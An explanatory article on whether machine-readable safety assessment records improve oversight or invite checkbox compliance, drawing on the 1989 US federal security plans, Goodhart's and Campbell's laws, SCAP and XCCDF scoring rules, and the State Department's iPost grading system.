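# Machine-readable safety evaluation records: whether they improve oversight or breed checkbox compliance

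## What a machine-readable assessment record is and what it is for

A machine-readable assessment record holds the result of a safety or security assessment in fixed, labelled fields, so software can process it without a person interpreting it. Computer security specialists have used such records since about 2000 to report which machines have known flaws or unsafe settings. Similar formats for test results from artificial intelligence (AI) models are now in development. Supporters expect them to help outsiders compare and recheck what an assessed organisation reports. Critics expect checkbox compliance, in which an organisation meets the form of a requirement without achieving its purpose.

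The worry that assessment records breed checkbox compliance is older than machine-readable formats. The Computer Security Act of 1987 required US federal agencies to write a security plan for each unclassified computer system that held sensitive information, and to submit the plans for review. In 1989 a joint team from NIST, the US standards institute, and the National Security Agency examined 1,583 plans from 63 civilian agencies and 27,992 from 441 Defense Department organisations. In its 1990 report, NIST IR 4409, the team warned that it could not tell whether the plans were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for use by federal agencies, quoted the warning in early 2026 in RFC-0024, a proposal to make machine-readable submissions compulsory.

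### What happened to the 1989 plans

The plans already looked much like modern records. For each control (a safeguard such as user identification or a contingency plan), the agency had to choose one of four answers: "in place", "planned", "in place and planned" or "not applicable". The reviewers then put the civilian agencies' answers into a database.

*Computer Security* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), compared 22 of the plans, from ten civilian agencies, with what the agencies had gone on to do. The plans listed 145 controls as not yet fully in place. A year later the agencies had implemented 55 of these, or 38 per cent, although only 4 per cent had later target dates. They had assigned responsibility for security in all seven cases where they had planned to, but had completed none of 14 planned certifications, none of 11 design reviews and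 one of 11 risk assessments. These figures come from agency officials, and GAO did not verify them. Officials blamed tight budgets and weak support from senior management, problems that a better form would not have fixed.

Some answers were also misleading. Many plans covered a group of systems, and some agencies reported a control as "in place" for the whole group when only a few of the systems had it. Percentages could also mislead when copied without the number of plans they were based on. In GAO's tabulation of the database, confidentiality controls were in place in 84 per cent of plans, but that percentage excludes missing and "not applicable" answers. Only 357 of the 1,542 plans had addressed the control at all, a figure GAO printed next to the percentage.

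The reviewers could not easily catch any of this because the plans contained so little detail. The plans were short by design, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses to outsiders, and some managers had only a few days to write them. The reviewers therefore commented mainly on whether a plan followed the instructions and on which general guidance applied. Most agency officials came to see the plans as "reporting requirements".

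Officials told GAO that the exercise had nonetheless made managers more aware of computer security, and some had found the form a useful framework for reviewing their systems. NIST planned to use the database to see which controls agencies across the government were struggling with, which no single plan could show. But officials at about a third of the agencies said they already had more thorough planning of their own, which made the exercise largely superfluous for them.

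### The parts of a record

People loosely use "the result" of an assessment to mean several things, which need separate names. Two invented examples help to distinguish them. In the first, an office requires passwords of at least 12 characters on its 400 laptops. In the second, a developer wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone break into computer networks.

An AI evaluation tests what a model does under stated conditions. In the second example, the evaluators choose a specific version of a model and a task set of 50 hacking exercises with known solutions. Software called an evaluation harness presents each exercise to the model and logs the prompts, answers and scores. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the evaluators' effort to bring out the most the model can do through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A model that fails an exercise on the first attempt may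 solve it on the tenth. The overall score summarizes the results as a number, such as the share of exercises solved.

| Term | Meaning | Office laptops | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | One test with a defined procedure and a defined set of possible results | Software compares a laptop's minimum password length with 12 | The harness gives the model one exercise and ten attempts at it |
| Result | What came out of the check | 370 laptops pass, 18 fail, 12 did not respond | 16 exercises solved, 34 unsolved |
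| Finding | What an assessor concludes from one or more results about a requirement or a risk | The office does not meet its own password rule | The model can carry out simple intrusions |
| Judgement | The reasoning that leads from results to a decision, including what the tests could not show | Look for the 12 silent laptops before fixing the 18, because some may be stolen | Test again before release, because several failures came from a faulty tool in the harness |

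A record may hold any of these. Its schema specifies which fields it has and what each field may contain. A schema for the laptops might allow only "pass", "fail" and "no response" in the result field. Conformance means that a record matches its schema. A record can conform and still be false, for example if it lists "pass" for a laptop that nobody tested.

Judgements are harder to fit into fields than results. The US Code definition of "machine-readable", which FedRAMP cites, requires a format that a computer can easily process without human intervention "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". A scanned letter fails the first requirement, and a column containing only passes and fails may fail the second if the schema has no place for the silent laptops or the faulty tool.

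A machine-readable record also need not be machine-generated. FedRAMP defines the two terms separately and reserves "machine-generated" for data that a computer process produces without human intervention or manipulation. When the 1989 reviewers put the agencies' answers into a database, software could sort and count them, but this did not change how reliable the answers were.

### The case for such records

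A single computer can have thousands of security settings, and a large organisation may run dozens of operating systems and thousands of applications. Checking all this by hand is slow and leads to mistakes. In *Guide to Adopting and Using the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)*, Quinn, Scarfone and colleagues (2010) argued that this problem called for a common format. They explained why NIST wanted organisations to adopt SCAP, the US standard suite for automated security checks and their results.

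The most obvious benefit of machine-readable records is speed. When someone announces a new flaw, an organisation with automated checks can look for it on all its machines without sending anyone to inspect them. It can also run its checks continuously, whereas an annual review only describes the machines on one day of the year.

Shared identifiers make assessment records easier to compare. Security products from different makers used to have their own names for the same flaw, so two reports on one computer could appear to disagree, and repairs were delayed while somebody worked out whether they did. Linking each setting to the general requirement it serves lets the same record be reused. NIST had done this for Windows Vista, matching individual settings to its catalogue of federal security controls, so a technician's scan for weak settings could also produce evidence for an auditor. Quinn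 and colleagues expected substantial savings from this, but they were writing for NIST, the agency behind SCAP, so the passage is best read as a statement of what the protocol should achieve.

Machine-readable records do address some of what went wrong in 1989. If software reports on each laptop separately, an administrator cannot mark a whole group "in place" with a single entry. If every result has a date, a reader can see how old it is. The benefit for AI evaluations is similar, perhaps greater, because a second team with the full log can rescore the model's answers without paying to run the test again. The team can compare two models fairly only if the record also shows how much elicitation each one had.

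### The case against

The main objections are about how people behave once something depends on a measure. These objections apply to paper forms as much as to data files. The best known comes from British monetary policy.

Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England found a fairly stable relation between how much money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If the relation was reliable, the Bank could control money growth through interest rates alone, and this became one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Over the next two years, lending and the money supply grew far faster than the relation predicted, probably in large part because banks now competed for deposits by offering much better rates. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a paper from the 1970s, drew general lessons from this experience. The lesson now called Goodhart's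 law is that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this wording as the original. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

Goodhart's original statement is narrower than the paraphrase and in one way more worrying, because it does not require anyone to cheat. Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity may be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were produced. Suppose offices with long passwords also have few break-ins, because careful administrators ensure both. If management starts to pay administrators by the number of laptops that pass the password check, they will sensibly fix that setting first. The pass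 rate will then rise and no longer predict break-ins, even though every recorded pass is true.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, argued in the 1970s that relying heavily on a number in public decisions puts people under pressure to corrupt it and distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In Texarkana, teaching contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in a test taught the children the answers to questions from that test. Police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes sometimes failed to record complaints. Some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to a string of earlier burglaries, quite possibly including some they had not committed, because each confession improved the figures. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He did not want to abolish tests, which he thought could be valuable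 where teachers aimed at general competence. An outside evaluator discovered the coaching in Texarkana, and Campbell wanted institutions to build in that kind of scrutiny.

The third objection is about the people who do the checking. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power described an "explosion" of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as audits spread to medicine, teaching and environmental management. Power argues that organisations rearrange their work so that an auditor can inspect it, and that auditors increasingly inspect the systems of control instead of the work. Everyone can then follow the procedure correctly and be reassured by it without learning much about how well the work goes. The 1989 reviewers fit this description closely, since they commented on whether plans followed the instructions.

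Power wrote in The Independent in 1994 that demanding audits were necessary and that without strict external oversight there were strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. He objected that a narrow kind of audit had pushed out other kinds of accountability, including face-to-face ones. Maltby rejected his larger thesis, that Britain had become an "audit society", in the title of *There is no such thing as audit society*, though she acknowledged its extraordinary success for an academic paper about audit. The narrower claim that reviewers can end up checking form, because form is all they have in front of them, doesn't depend on that thesis. Cases like that of the 1989 plans are enough to support it.

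Making records machine-readable can both strengthen and weaken oversight. Software can easily add up thousands of results and rank the organisations behind them. This makes it tempting to attach rewards to the ranking, which creates the pressure that Campbell described. The total also leaves out anything the records have no field for. But software also makes it easier for outside evaluators to repeat checks and look for odd patterns across many records, provided they can access the underlying systems or logs and don't have to rely on the summary.

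### When a record improves oversight

Oversight is the ability of someone other than the assessed party to detect a problem and have it corrected. A record improves oversight if it leads someone to detect or fix a problem that would otherwise have remained. It does harm if it gives people more confidence than the evidence supports. Neither the number of records organisations file nor the share that conform to the schema is evidence of either effect.

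One record can both improve oversight and encourage checkbox compliance, and the 1989 plans probably did. They made managers pay attention to security, but they also let agencies count a control as "in place" on systems that lacked it. The benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows how many of the 55 controls the agencies would have installed anyway. The same problem arises with other records, and evidence that a record helped is strongest when someone can identify a specific flaw it revealed or compare similar organisations with and without it.

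Records fail this test in four main ways. Poor adoption means that too few organisations produce the records, or that nobody who receives them uses them. Gaming means that people improve the result without improving what it should measure, as the contractors in Texarkana did. A record goes stale when the system or the threat changes but nobody updates the entry. Finally, there may be gaps in coverage, the share of the systems, risks or conditions of concern that a check examined. These gaps are easy to overlook because they produce no bad result, as with the 1,185 plans missing from GAO's 84 per cent.

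## How a written security rule becomes an automated check

The US Defense Department issues Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), which list the settings that administrators must apply to particular products. The May 2026 guide for Windows 11 requires passwords of at least 14 characters. This is one of the easiest security rules to automate, yet the stored result of the automated check still leaves out part of the rule's meaning.

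### From prose to a stored result

STIG Viewer's *Passwords must, at a minimum, be 14 characters* (2026) lists the rule with an identifier, V-253303, and a severity of "medium". The rule exists because attackers can crack weak passwords and get into the device or its network. To check it, an administrator opens the Windows policy editor, looks up "Minimum password length" and reports a finding if the value is below 14. The administrator fixes the problem by setting the value to 14.

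A person can check one laptop against a written security rule in a minute, but somebody has to rewrite the rule in two formal languages before software can check 400 laptops.

The first is the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF), which holds the checklist. An XCCDF entry keeps the rule's title, reason and repair as text for people to read, and adds fields for software, including a weight for scoring and a pointer to a test. The required password length can have its own field, so that each organisation can adjust it. *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* (Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a password setting with a default of 8 characters and a "high" option of 14.

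The second language is OVAL, the Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language, which describes the test. The software reads one part of the machine's state, here the Windows password policy, and compares it with an expected value. XCCDF can pass that value to OVAL as a variable, so an office that wants 12-character passwords can change one field in its checklist without editing the test.

OVAL returns "true" or "false", which the software has to convert into a pass or a fail. *Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)* (Prisaca, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) sets out how. If the test checks a setting, "true" means the machine complies, so the result is a pass, but if the test looks for a known flaw, "true" means the machine has the flaw, so the result is a fail.

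The scanning tool then stores the result with the results of the other rules for that machine. The record lists the checklist, the machine, the tool, the account the tool used, and the start and end times. It also includes the value the tool tested against, so a reader can tell a pass at 14 characters from a pass at 8.

Below that level, the detail varies. SCAP tools must be able to produce both full results, which include the data collected from the machine, and "thin" results, which contain little more than each test's identifier and outcome. In a thin record, a laptop with a 13-character password minimum and a laptop that requires no password are both recorded as "fail".

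### The parts of SCAP and the people who write the content

XCCDF and OVAL are two of the specifications that make up SCAP. Prisaca and colleagues list 12 in version 1.4, apparently by counting the two supported versions of CVSS separately.

| Component | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| XCCDF | The checklist, and the format for its results |
| OVAL | Tests of a machine's state |
| OCIL (Open Checklist Interactive Language) | Questions for people, or for data that someone has already collected |
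| ARF (Asset Reporting Format) | A package that links results to the machine and the checklist |
| Asset Identification | Fields that identify the machine, such as its host name and network address |
| CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) | Standard names for hardware, operating systems and applications |
| CCE (Common Configuration Enumeration) | Identifiers for configuration settings |
| CVE | Identifiers for known flaws |
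| CVSS | Severity scores for flaws |
| CCSS (Common Configuration Scoring System) | Severity scores for unsafe settings |
| TMSAD (Trust Model for Security Automation Data) | Digital signatures that reveal later changes to a file |

Specific requirements, such as how long a password should be on Windows 11, come from the people who write the checklists and tests, known as SCAP content, and not from these specifications. For the STIGs, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the rules and most of the automated tests. The Naval Information Warfare Center (NIWC) Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, writes further tests and publishes them in its *SCAP Content Repository*. NIST's *Checklist Repository*, a public US government catalogue, links to checklists for many products. One entry, on the *Download Checklist Resource* page, offers a Windows 10 checklist in SCAP 1.4 form and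 lists NIWC Atlantic as its author.

The work on checklists goes back to the Cyber Security Research and Development Act of 2002, which required NIST to develop lists of settings that minimise security risks. NIST cited this task in the first version of XCCDF, a checklist format. Neal Ziring of the National Security Agency, an early author of the format, wrote *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.1* (2006). Version 1.2 followed in 2011, and the edition by Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) made it an international standard, ISO/IEC 18180.

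### Nine possible results

A check in XCCDF can have nine results, and only two of them are a plain pass or fail.

| Result | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The machine meets all the rule's conditions | Counts as passed |
| Fixed | The machine failed, and then a tool or a person repaired it | Counts as passed |
| Fail | The machine does not meet all the conditions | Counts as not passed |
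| Error | The tool could not finish the check, for example because it lacked the necessary privileges | Counts as not passed |
| Unknown | The tool met a problem, such as output it could not interpret | Counts as not passed |
| Not applicable | The rule concerns another version of the system, or a feature that the machine lacks | Drops out |
| Not checked | The tool did not evaluate the rule, for example because the entry has no test or uses a language that the tool does not support | Drops out |
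| Not selected | The rule was switched off in the checklist | Drops out |
| Informational | The check only collects information for auditors or administrators | Drops out |

A check often ends without an answer, so the schema needs results other than pass and fail. With only those two, the tool would have to report an unfinished check as a pass, which could hide a problem, or as a fail, which would send an administrator to repair a setting that may be fine. The values "error" and "not checked" let the tool record that the setting's status is unknown.

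Each XCCDF record describes one machine, so the 12 laptops that did not respond in the office example would have no record in which to enter any of the nine results. Someone would have to compare the records with a list of the office's laptops to notice that those 12 were missing.

### How the score treats missing results

Suppose a checklist has 100 rules of equal weight. A machine passes 60 and fails 10, and the tool does not check the other 30. The score excludes unchecked rules, so it is 60/70, or 86 per cent. The machine's true compliance could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if it fails all 30, to 90 per cent, if it passes them all. If the tool had tried those 30 rules and returned "error", they would have counted in the denominator and the score would be 60 per cent.

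Waltermire and colleagues define four scoring models. All of them leave out unchecked rules.

| Model | Method | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Averages the rules within each group, then averages the groups, using weights at both levels | 86 out of 100, if the checklist has no groups |
| Flat | Adds up the weights of the rules that passed, against the total weight of the rules that count | 60 out of 70 |
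| Flat unweighted | The same, but treats every weight above zero as 1 | 60 out of 70 |
| Absolute | Gives 1 if every applicable rule passes, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Even the absolute model, which looks the strictest because a single failure brings the score to zero, does not count unchecked rules. Suppose administrators now repair the ten failures and do nothing about the 30 unchecked rules. The absolute score becomes 1 and the default score 100, although nobody has looked at almost a third of the checklist. The flat score becomes 70 out of 70, so a reader who knows the checklist's length can at least tell that 30 rules are missing. But the field for the maximum is optional, and Waltermire and colleagues warn that flat scores for different systems may not be comparable because the maximum varies.

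The default model is the only one that every tool must support, and its score also depends on how the author arranges the checklist. Suppose the author puts 10 of the 100 rules in one group and 90 in another, and gives the groups equal weight. The same machine with the same settings can then score 50 or 92, depending on which rules are in the small group. If they are the ten it fails, the small group scores 0, the large group scores 100, and the average is 50. If they are ten it passes, the small group scores 100, the large group scores 83 (50 out of 60), and the average is 92.

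An organisation can also tailor a checklist by switching rules off or changing their weights, sometimes for good reason, such as when old software stops working under a particular setting. But switching off the ten failed rules would also raise the score from 86 to 100. The record must have an entry for every rule that remains selected, but it may omit the others. Prisaca and colleagues require the record to identify any tailoring file the tool used, so an outsider who has that file can find the change.

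Readers can therefore count the unchecked rules and, with some effort, find out which ones the organisation removed, but only if they have the full record rather than just the score.

### What the translation loses

The 14-character minimum is a judgement. Microsoft's *Minimum password length* recommends at least 8 for the same setting, and Waltermire and colleagues imagine a low-risk system that needs 8 characters and a moderate-risk one that needs 12. The STIG explains why weak passwords are dangerous but not why the minimum is 14. Windows may have influenced the choice. Microsoft's *Minimum Password Length auditing and enforcement on certain versions of Windows* explains that Windows accepts no minimum above 14 unless an administrator enables a further setting. The test contains only the number and none of this reasoning.

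The test also covers only a small part of the rule's purpose, which is to stop attackers from cracking passwords, because the software only reads one policy setting. Windows applies the minimum when someone sets or changes a password, so an account with an older and shorter password can remain on a laptop that passes. The setting still allows 14-character passwords that are easy to guess.

A test can also fail a machine that is safe. If everyone in an office signs in with a smart card, a short minimum password length matters much less, but the test will still fail the machine unless its author allowed for smart cards. A machine can even fail for being stricter than the rule requires. Under the STIG, a machine fails if its minimum is "less than" 14, so a test that requires exactly 14 would wrongly fail a machine set to 16. Waltermire and colleagues give a similar example, in which a machine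 fails because access to part of its configuration is more restricted than the test's author expected.

In that example, an auditor inspects the machine by hand and changes the result to a pass. XCCDF provides an "override" for such cases. The auditor has to record the old result, the new one, the time, the name of the person who authorised the change and an explanation in prose. This is one place where a largely automated record preserves a person's reasoning. But the main result field must show the new value, so software that reads only that field treats the auditor's pass like any other. Someone has to open the override to judge the explanation.

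### How many rules software can check

Many rules have no automated test. NIWC Atlantic (2025) counted 6,102 rules in 38 Defense Department checklists (STIGs). Of these, 4,433 had an automated test, and a person had to check the other 1,669, or 27 per cent. The count includes only products for which somebody has written SCAP content, so the manual share across all STIGs is probably higher.

The share of rules that software can check varies widely between products. Software can check all 41 rules for Microsoft's Defender antivirus program and 227 of the 258 for Windows 11, but only about a third of those for Solaris 11, a server operating system. In one of the two checklists for Cisco's IOS-XE routers, a person has to check 91 of the 97 rules. This is probably because the right choice for many router settings depends on what the network is for, which software cannot work out from the router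 alone.

Some manual rules may need human judgement, but others are manual only because nobody has written a test yet. DISA had automated none of the 44 rules for Microsoft's IIS 10 web server, and NIWC Atlantic then automated 26 of them. O'Neill (2026) reports in *NIWC Atlantic Overhauls National SCAP Standards to Secure Defense Networks* that, by June 2026, new versions of OVAL and the new SCAP 1.4 content had increased the number of automated STIG checks by 25 per cent. This is the Navy centre's account of its own work, but it fits the earlier counts.

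SCAP handles the remaining rules with questionnaires written in OCIL. A questionnaire can contain questions for an administrator, give step-by-step directions for inspecting a machine, or use an existing database. Prisaca and colleagues advise against using OCIL where OVAL can do the same check correctly. A single checklist can use both. The *oscap user manual*, the guide to OpenSCAP's open-source scanning tool, shows a checklist for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 that refers to both an OVAL file and an OCIL file.

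A questionnaire puts a person's answer in the same record as the automated results, but as with the 1989 plans, this does not make the answer more reliable. If the 31 manual rules for Windows 11 instead stay in the checklist with no questionnaire or other test, the tool marks them "not checked", and a machine that passes the other 227 rules still gets a perfect score.

### What SCAP achieved and where it fell short

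SCAP solves several practical problems for rules that software can test. An OVAL test applies the same comparison to every laptop, which a tired administrator might not. The record names the checklist version and the values used, so a second team can repeat the scan months later and look for changes. Many organisations can also reuse a check that one has written. Waltermire and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital group that downloads a university's server checklist and a government agency's stricter additions, then adapts both to its own policy. The STIG checklists show similar sharing in practice, with DISA and NIWC Atlantic automating different rules in the same checklist.

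For results to be comparable across tools, the tools must share a meaning of "pass" as well as a file format. Prisaca and colleagues give the example of two rules, one that requires a program and one that forbids it. If both use the program's standard CPE name, a pass means the program is present under the first rule but absent under the second. SCAP therefore fixes the meaning of a pass for each type of identifier. For a CPE name, a pass means the tool found the product, so whoever writes the rule forbidding the program has to mark its result as reversed.

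It is less clear how well this worked. *Lessons Learned from Almost a Decade of SCAP*, a 2019 BorderlessCyber conference abstract, called the effort very successful overall, with dozens of compliant tools and many large organisations relying on it. The abstract also listed recurring problems with complexity, interoperability and maintaining content.

Charles Schmidt, who co-wrote XCCDF 1.2, was more critical. In *Spotlight on Standards*, Schmidt (2019) wrote that the US government was a major user of SCAP but that commercial companies had adopted it less. Many security vendors either left it out of their tools or supported it in ways that made it harder to exchange data with other vendors' tools. The content had gaps, and checks came out long after the products they covered. Scans were still periodic, while administrators needed to know about changes as they happened. Schmidt concluded that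 SCAP had fallen short of its goal of a common framework. This criticism carries more weight than the praise because Schmidt helped build the system and had every reason to present it well.

Two of these problems are more about people and money than file formats. Somebody has to write new tests whenever a product changes, and a vendor with a working private format gains little from making its results easy to move to a competitor's tool. A better specification can reduce the effort involved, but it cannot provide people to write the tests or change the vendors' incentives.

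In 2019 Schmidt was inviting volunteers to help with SCAP 2.0, a major revision that would add real-time assessment. On 8 June 2026, NIST (2026) instead released SCAP 1.4, which dropped the requirements for compatibility with older versions, removed other requirements that nobody used, and revised the rules for digital signatures. O'Neill credits NIWC Atlantic with pushing for the update because the existing specifications were becoming obsolete. DISA and the US Space Force funded it, so SCAP still depends heavily on the Defense Department.

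NIST has also closed its programme for validating SCAP products, as its *End-of-Life Announcement* explains. NIWC Atlantic is developing cheap ways for vendors to declare their own compliance, which it hopes will bring more private companies into the market. XCCDF remains at version 1.2, so a tool that follows the 2026 standard still leaves unchecked rules out of the score.

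## What a clean report leaves unexamined: the State Department's iPost and the Equifax breach

In the late 2000s the US State Department built iPost, a system that scored tens of thousands of machines together and, unlike XCCDF, added risk points when a scan was missing. It helped the department find and fix known flaws faster, but it covered only part of the network, and the scans it relied on often missed machines. The fullest account is *Information Security* (2011), an audit by GAO, the congressional auditor that had followed up on the 1989 plans.

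### How iPost graded an embassy

Congress began giving federal departments letter grades for computer security in 2002, and the State Department received four Fs and one D- in the first five years. Officials in Washington could not fix many of the underlying problems themselves because the department had computers in more than 260 embassies, consulates and other posts, so in July 2008 they started grading the posts.

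iPost took its data from three kinds of tool. A scanner searched machines over the network for known flaws and unsafe settings. Microsoft's Systems Management Server (SMS) ran a small program, called an agent, on each machine and reported on patches, antivirus files and installed software. Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users and computers, supplied the ages of passwords. iPost turned all this into points under ten headings, with more points meaning more risk. These were the rules in August 2010:

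| Component | Source | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | Scanner | From 0.01 to 10 for each flaw |
| Missing patches | SMS | 3, 6, 9 or 10 for each patch, depending on its importance |
| Unsafe settings | Scanner | A small score for each failed check, usually below 1 |
| Old antivirus file | SMS | 6 a day, after six days' grace |
| Standard software missing or in an unapproved version | SMS | 5 for each product |
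| Old user passwords | Active Directory | 1 for each day over 60, or a fixed 200 if the directory has no date for the last change |
| Old computer-account passwords | Active Directory | 1 for each day over 35 |
| SMS agent not reporting properly | SMS | 100, plus 10 for each day since its last correct report, after 5 to 30 days' grace |
| No scan for flaws | Scanner | 5 after 15 days, plus 1 for each further 7 days |
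| No scan of settings | Scanner | 5 after 30 days, plus 1 for each further 15 days |

The department based its points for known flaws on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10. It cubed each severity score and divided the result by 100, so a flaw rated 10 got 10 points, a flaw rated 8 got 5.12 and a flaw rated 4 got 0.64. The department considered one flaw rated 8 far more dangerous than two rated 4, but adding the raw scores would have counted them equally.

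iPost then added up each site's points and divided by the number of machines, so that large and small sites could compete fairly. In a sample report that GAO reprinted, a site had 14,151.6 points and an average of 24.3, which implies about 580 machines. It ranked 181st of 464 sites. Known flaws contributed 3.3 points to the average and missed scans for flaws contributed 3.0, so at this site missing evidence counted for almost as much as the flaws the scanner had found.

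The average determined a letter grade, from A+ to F-. If local staff could not fix a problem, the department could grant an exception and move the points to whoever could. The first big case came in March 2009, after scanners found that an administrative program supplied by headquarters relied on a version of Java two generations out of date. Embassy security managers complained that their grades were suffering because of software they could not change, and the department reassigned the points to the headquarters executive in charge of the program.

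### What improved

Before iPost, the department tested the security controls on its main unclassified network, OpenNet, every three years. iPost collected data on tens of thousands of Windows machines at intervals ranging from a couple of days to two weeks. Frequent collection mattered because the network changed quickly. The department compared two full scans taken 15 days apart and estimated that the network had 150 to 200 significant software changes a week, or about 24,000 over three years.

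Administrators used the data. GAO surveyed 73 of the 491 units in iPost and got 40 replies. Of the officials who replied, 31 said they looked at iPost at least once a week, and 34 found it very or moderately helpful for identifying flaws. Some described specific repairs. At one site, for example, new desktops arrived with obsolete software installed, and the administrator removed it before anyone used them. The sample was not representative, and officials who ignored iPost may also have been less likely to answer a survey about it.

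The respondents found the details more useful than the grades. Thirty-two said a score for each flaw was very or moderately helpful in deciding what to fix first, compared with 24 for letter grades and 22 for the ranking against other sites.

The trade magazine FedTech (2012) reported that security officials could also raise the weight of a problem that worried them, which let headquarters direct attention to it. In early 2010, after the Operation Aurora attacks were disclosed, the department had to install an Internet Explorer patch on 94,200 workstations at once. It set aside the usual scale and gave the problem a "special threat designation". GAO accepted that iPost had helped the department respond to such new threats.

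The department's main evidence was that measured risk on its personal computers and servers fell by 89 per cent in the year to July 2009. By July 2010, it put the total fall at 93 per cent.

### What the 89 per cent measures

The figure measures a fall in points, not in the number of flaws or the chance of a break-in. Suppose a machine has one flaw rated 10 and five rated 4, which gives it a score of 13.2 points. Fixing the worst flaw reduces the score by 76 per cent, although five of the six flaws remain. This may well be the right flaw to fix first, and the department designed the scale to encourage that choice. But a reader who sees only the percentage will probably think that far fewer flaws remain.

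Scores could also fall for reasons unrelated to repairs. An exception lowered an embassy's score by moving points elsewhere, while the old version of Java stayed on its machines. When the department introduced a new vendor's scanner, which scored groups of flaws differently, it adjusted the results so that sites would not be penalised. GAO thought these changes might be fair but warned managers not to assume that a lower score meant less risk. Moving points between units should not by itself reduce the department's total, so exceptions cannot easily explain the 89 per cent, but the scanner adjustments are harder to rule out.

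A stronger test would be whether attackers succeeded less often. The attack figures in the department's reply to GAO rose from 2,104 incidents in 2008 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2010 alone, and the share involving malicious software grew from 39 to 84 per cent. This doesn't show that iPost failed, because attackers may have tried harder, staff may have reported more, and the numbers might have been worse without iPost. But the department did not compare graded sites with similar ungraded ones, so nobody can say how much harm the fall in points prevented.

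The best evidence for iPost is therefore more modest. Officials described specific repairs, and they could see flaws within days that might otherwise have gone unseen until the next three-year review.

### What people did with the grades

One official told GAO that the letter grade helped him decide whether to work on flaws. If the grade was below an A, he fixed them. Otherwise, he could turn to other things.

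This is a reasonable way for someone with too much to do to use a grade, provided that an A means the machines are in good shape, but at first it did not. The department gave an A+ to any site that averaged 40 points or fewer per machine, the equivalent of four flaws of the highest severity on every computer. It admitted that this was "hardly laudable" but argued that if every site had started with a D or an F, managers would have seen no progress and given up. By late 2009 too many sites had As and Bs, so in early 2010 the department began to raise the standard in six steps that would make the same grade three times as hard to get.

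This was probably good management. To motivate people, the grades had to be achievable and had to get harder to earn as people improved. But the official was using them to judge whether the remaining flaws were safe to leave, and grades set to motivate people are a poor guide to that. The standard for an A also changed between 2009 and 2011, so anyone comparing grades from those years would have needed the grading scale for each.

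Bad grades did not always lead to action either. The department was supposed to send a warning letter to any site graded C- or worse for three months in a row. Between April 2009 and March 2010 it sent letters to 62 of 483 sites, but it missed six others that should have received one, and 33 sites that received a letter should have received more. iPost generally identified the administrator of each machine but not the person responsible for the whole site. When GAO asked who was responsible, the department gave wrong answers for several units.

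The problem of who would act on the data lasted for years. In 2017 the State Department's inspector general found that a third of overseas inspection reports over three years described information security officers not performing their duties.

### Machines the score left out

A clean result can mislead because a machine was never on the list, the scan did not reach it, or the scan missed a flaw. iPost had all three problems, and each needs a different remedy.

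iPost scored only Windows computers. OpenNet also had about 5,000 routers and switches, as well as firewalls, databases, mainframes and machines with other operating systems. An attacker who controlled one of these could use it to reach the Windows machines, but none of them could affect a site's grade. Officials told GAO that they had wanted to prove the idea on Windows first. Most of the devices on the network ran Windows, and Microsoft's tools already collected the data.

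According to the department's documentation, the ten components were likewise areas of risk "for which measurement data were readily available". iPost therefore had nothing on physical protection, staff vetting or plans for keeping services going in an emergency. Starting with the available data let the department launch quickly and at low cost, but it became dangerous later, when people treated the total as a measure of a site's overall security. GAO also found that the department had not reviewed whether it was still monitoring the right things.

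Even the number of Windows machines was uncertain. Department-wide reports gave totals ranging from about 84,000 to 121,000. If the highest figure was correct, the lowest omitted about 37,000 machines. The total also affected the scores, because iPost divided points by the number of machines. The same number of points would produce an average 44 per cent higher with the smallest total than with the largest.

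Some inconsistencies came from labeling. At all 15 sites GAO examined, the summary screen and the printed reports showed different numbers of machines that had missed a settings scan. An official explained that the screen counted machines missed over two weekly cycles, while the reports counted only the current week. Both numbers could be correct, but iPost did not indicate that they covered different periods.

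iPost did have one good way of dealing with uncertainty about ownership. If the department could not work out who was responsible for a machine, it put the machine in an "unassigned" site, where it remained visible, instead of dropping it.

The department still had trouble keeping track of its equipment more than a decade later. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that the department had not set up its central inventory database to draw on all available sources. GAO also identified 23,689 hardware systems that had reached the end of their supported life. The department's bureaus bought much of their own equipment and ran many of their own systems. GAO recommended giving the chief information officer access to equipment at bureaus and posts to monitor it. Bureaus that manage their own machines may have little reason to report them to a central office that will grade them.

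### Machines the scans missed

The department's schedule required scanning every Windows machine for known flaws every seven days. GAO checked 15 sites over eight weeks in the summer of 2010, during which the sites should have produced a total of 120 complete weekly scans.

| Share of the site's Windows machines scanned | Share of the 120 weekly scans |
|---|---|
| All | 7 per cent |
| 80 to 99 per cent | 54 per cent |
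| 40 to 79 per cent | 11 per cent, by subtraction |
| Under 40 per cent | 28 per cent |

At ten of the 15 sites, the scanner checked no machines in at least one week and nobody rescheduled the scan. The department's documentation listed three ordinary causes: a machine could be switched off, its network address could be outside the range the scanner searched, or the scanner could lack permission to examine it. Federal law required testing only once a year, so the department was missing its own, much stricter target. Even so, an administrator who saw few flaws on the screen could not assume that the scanner had looked for them that week.

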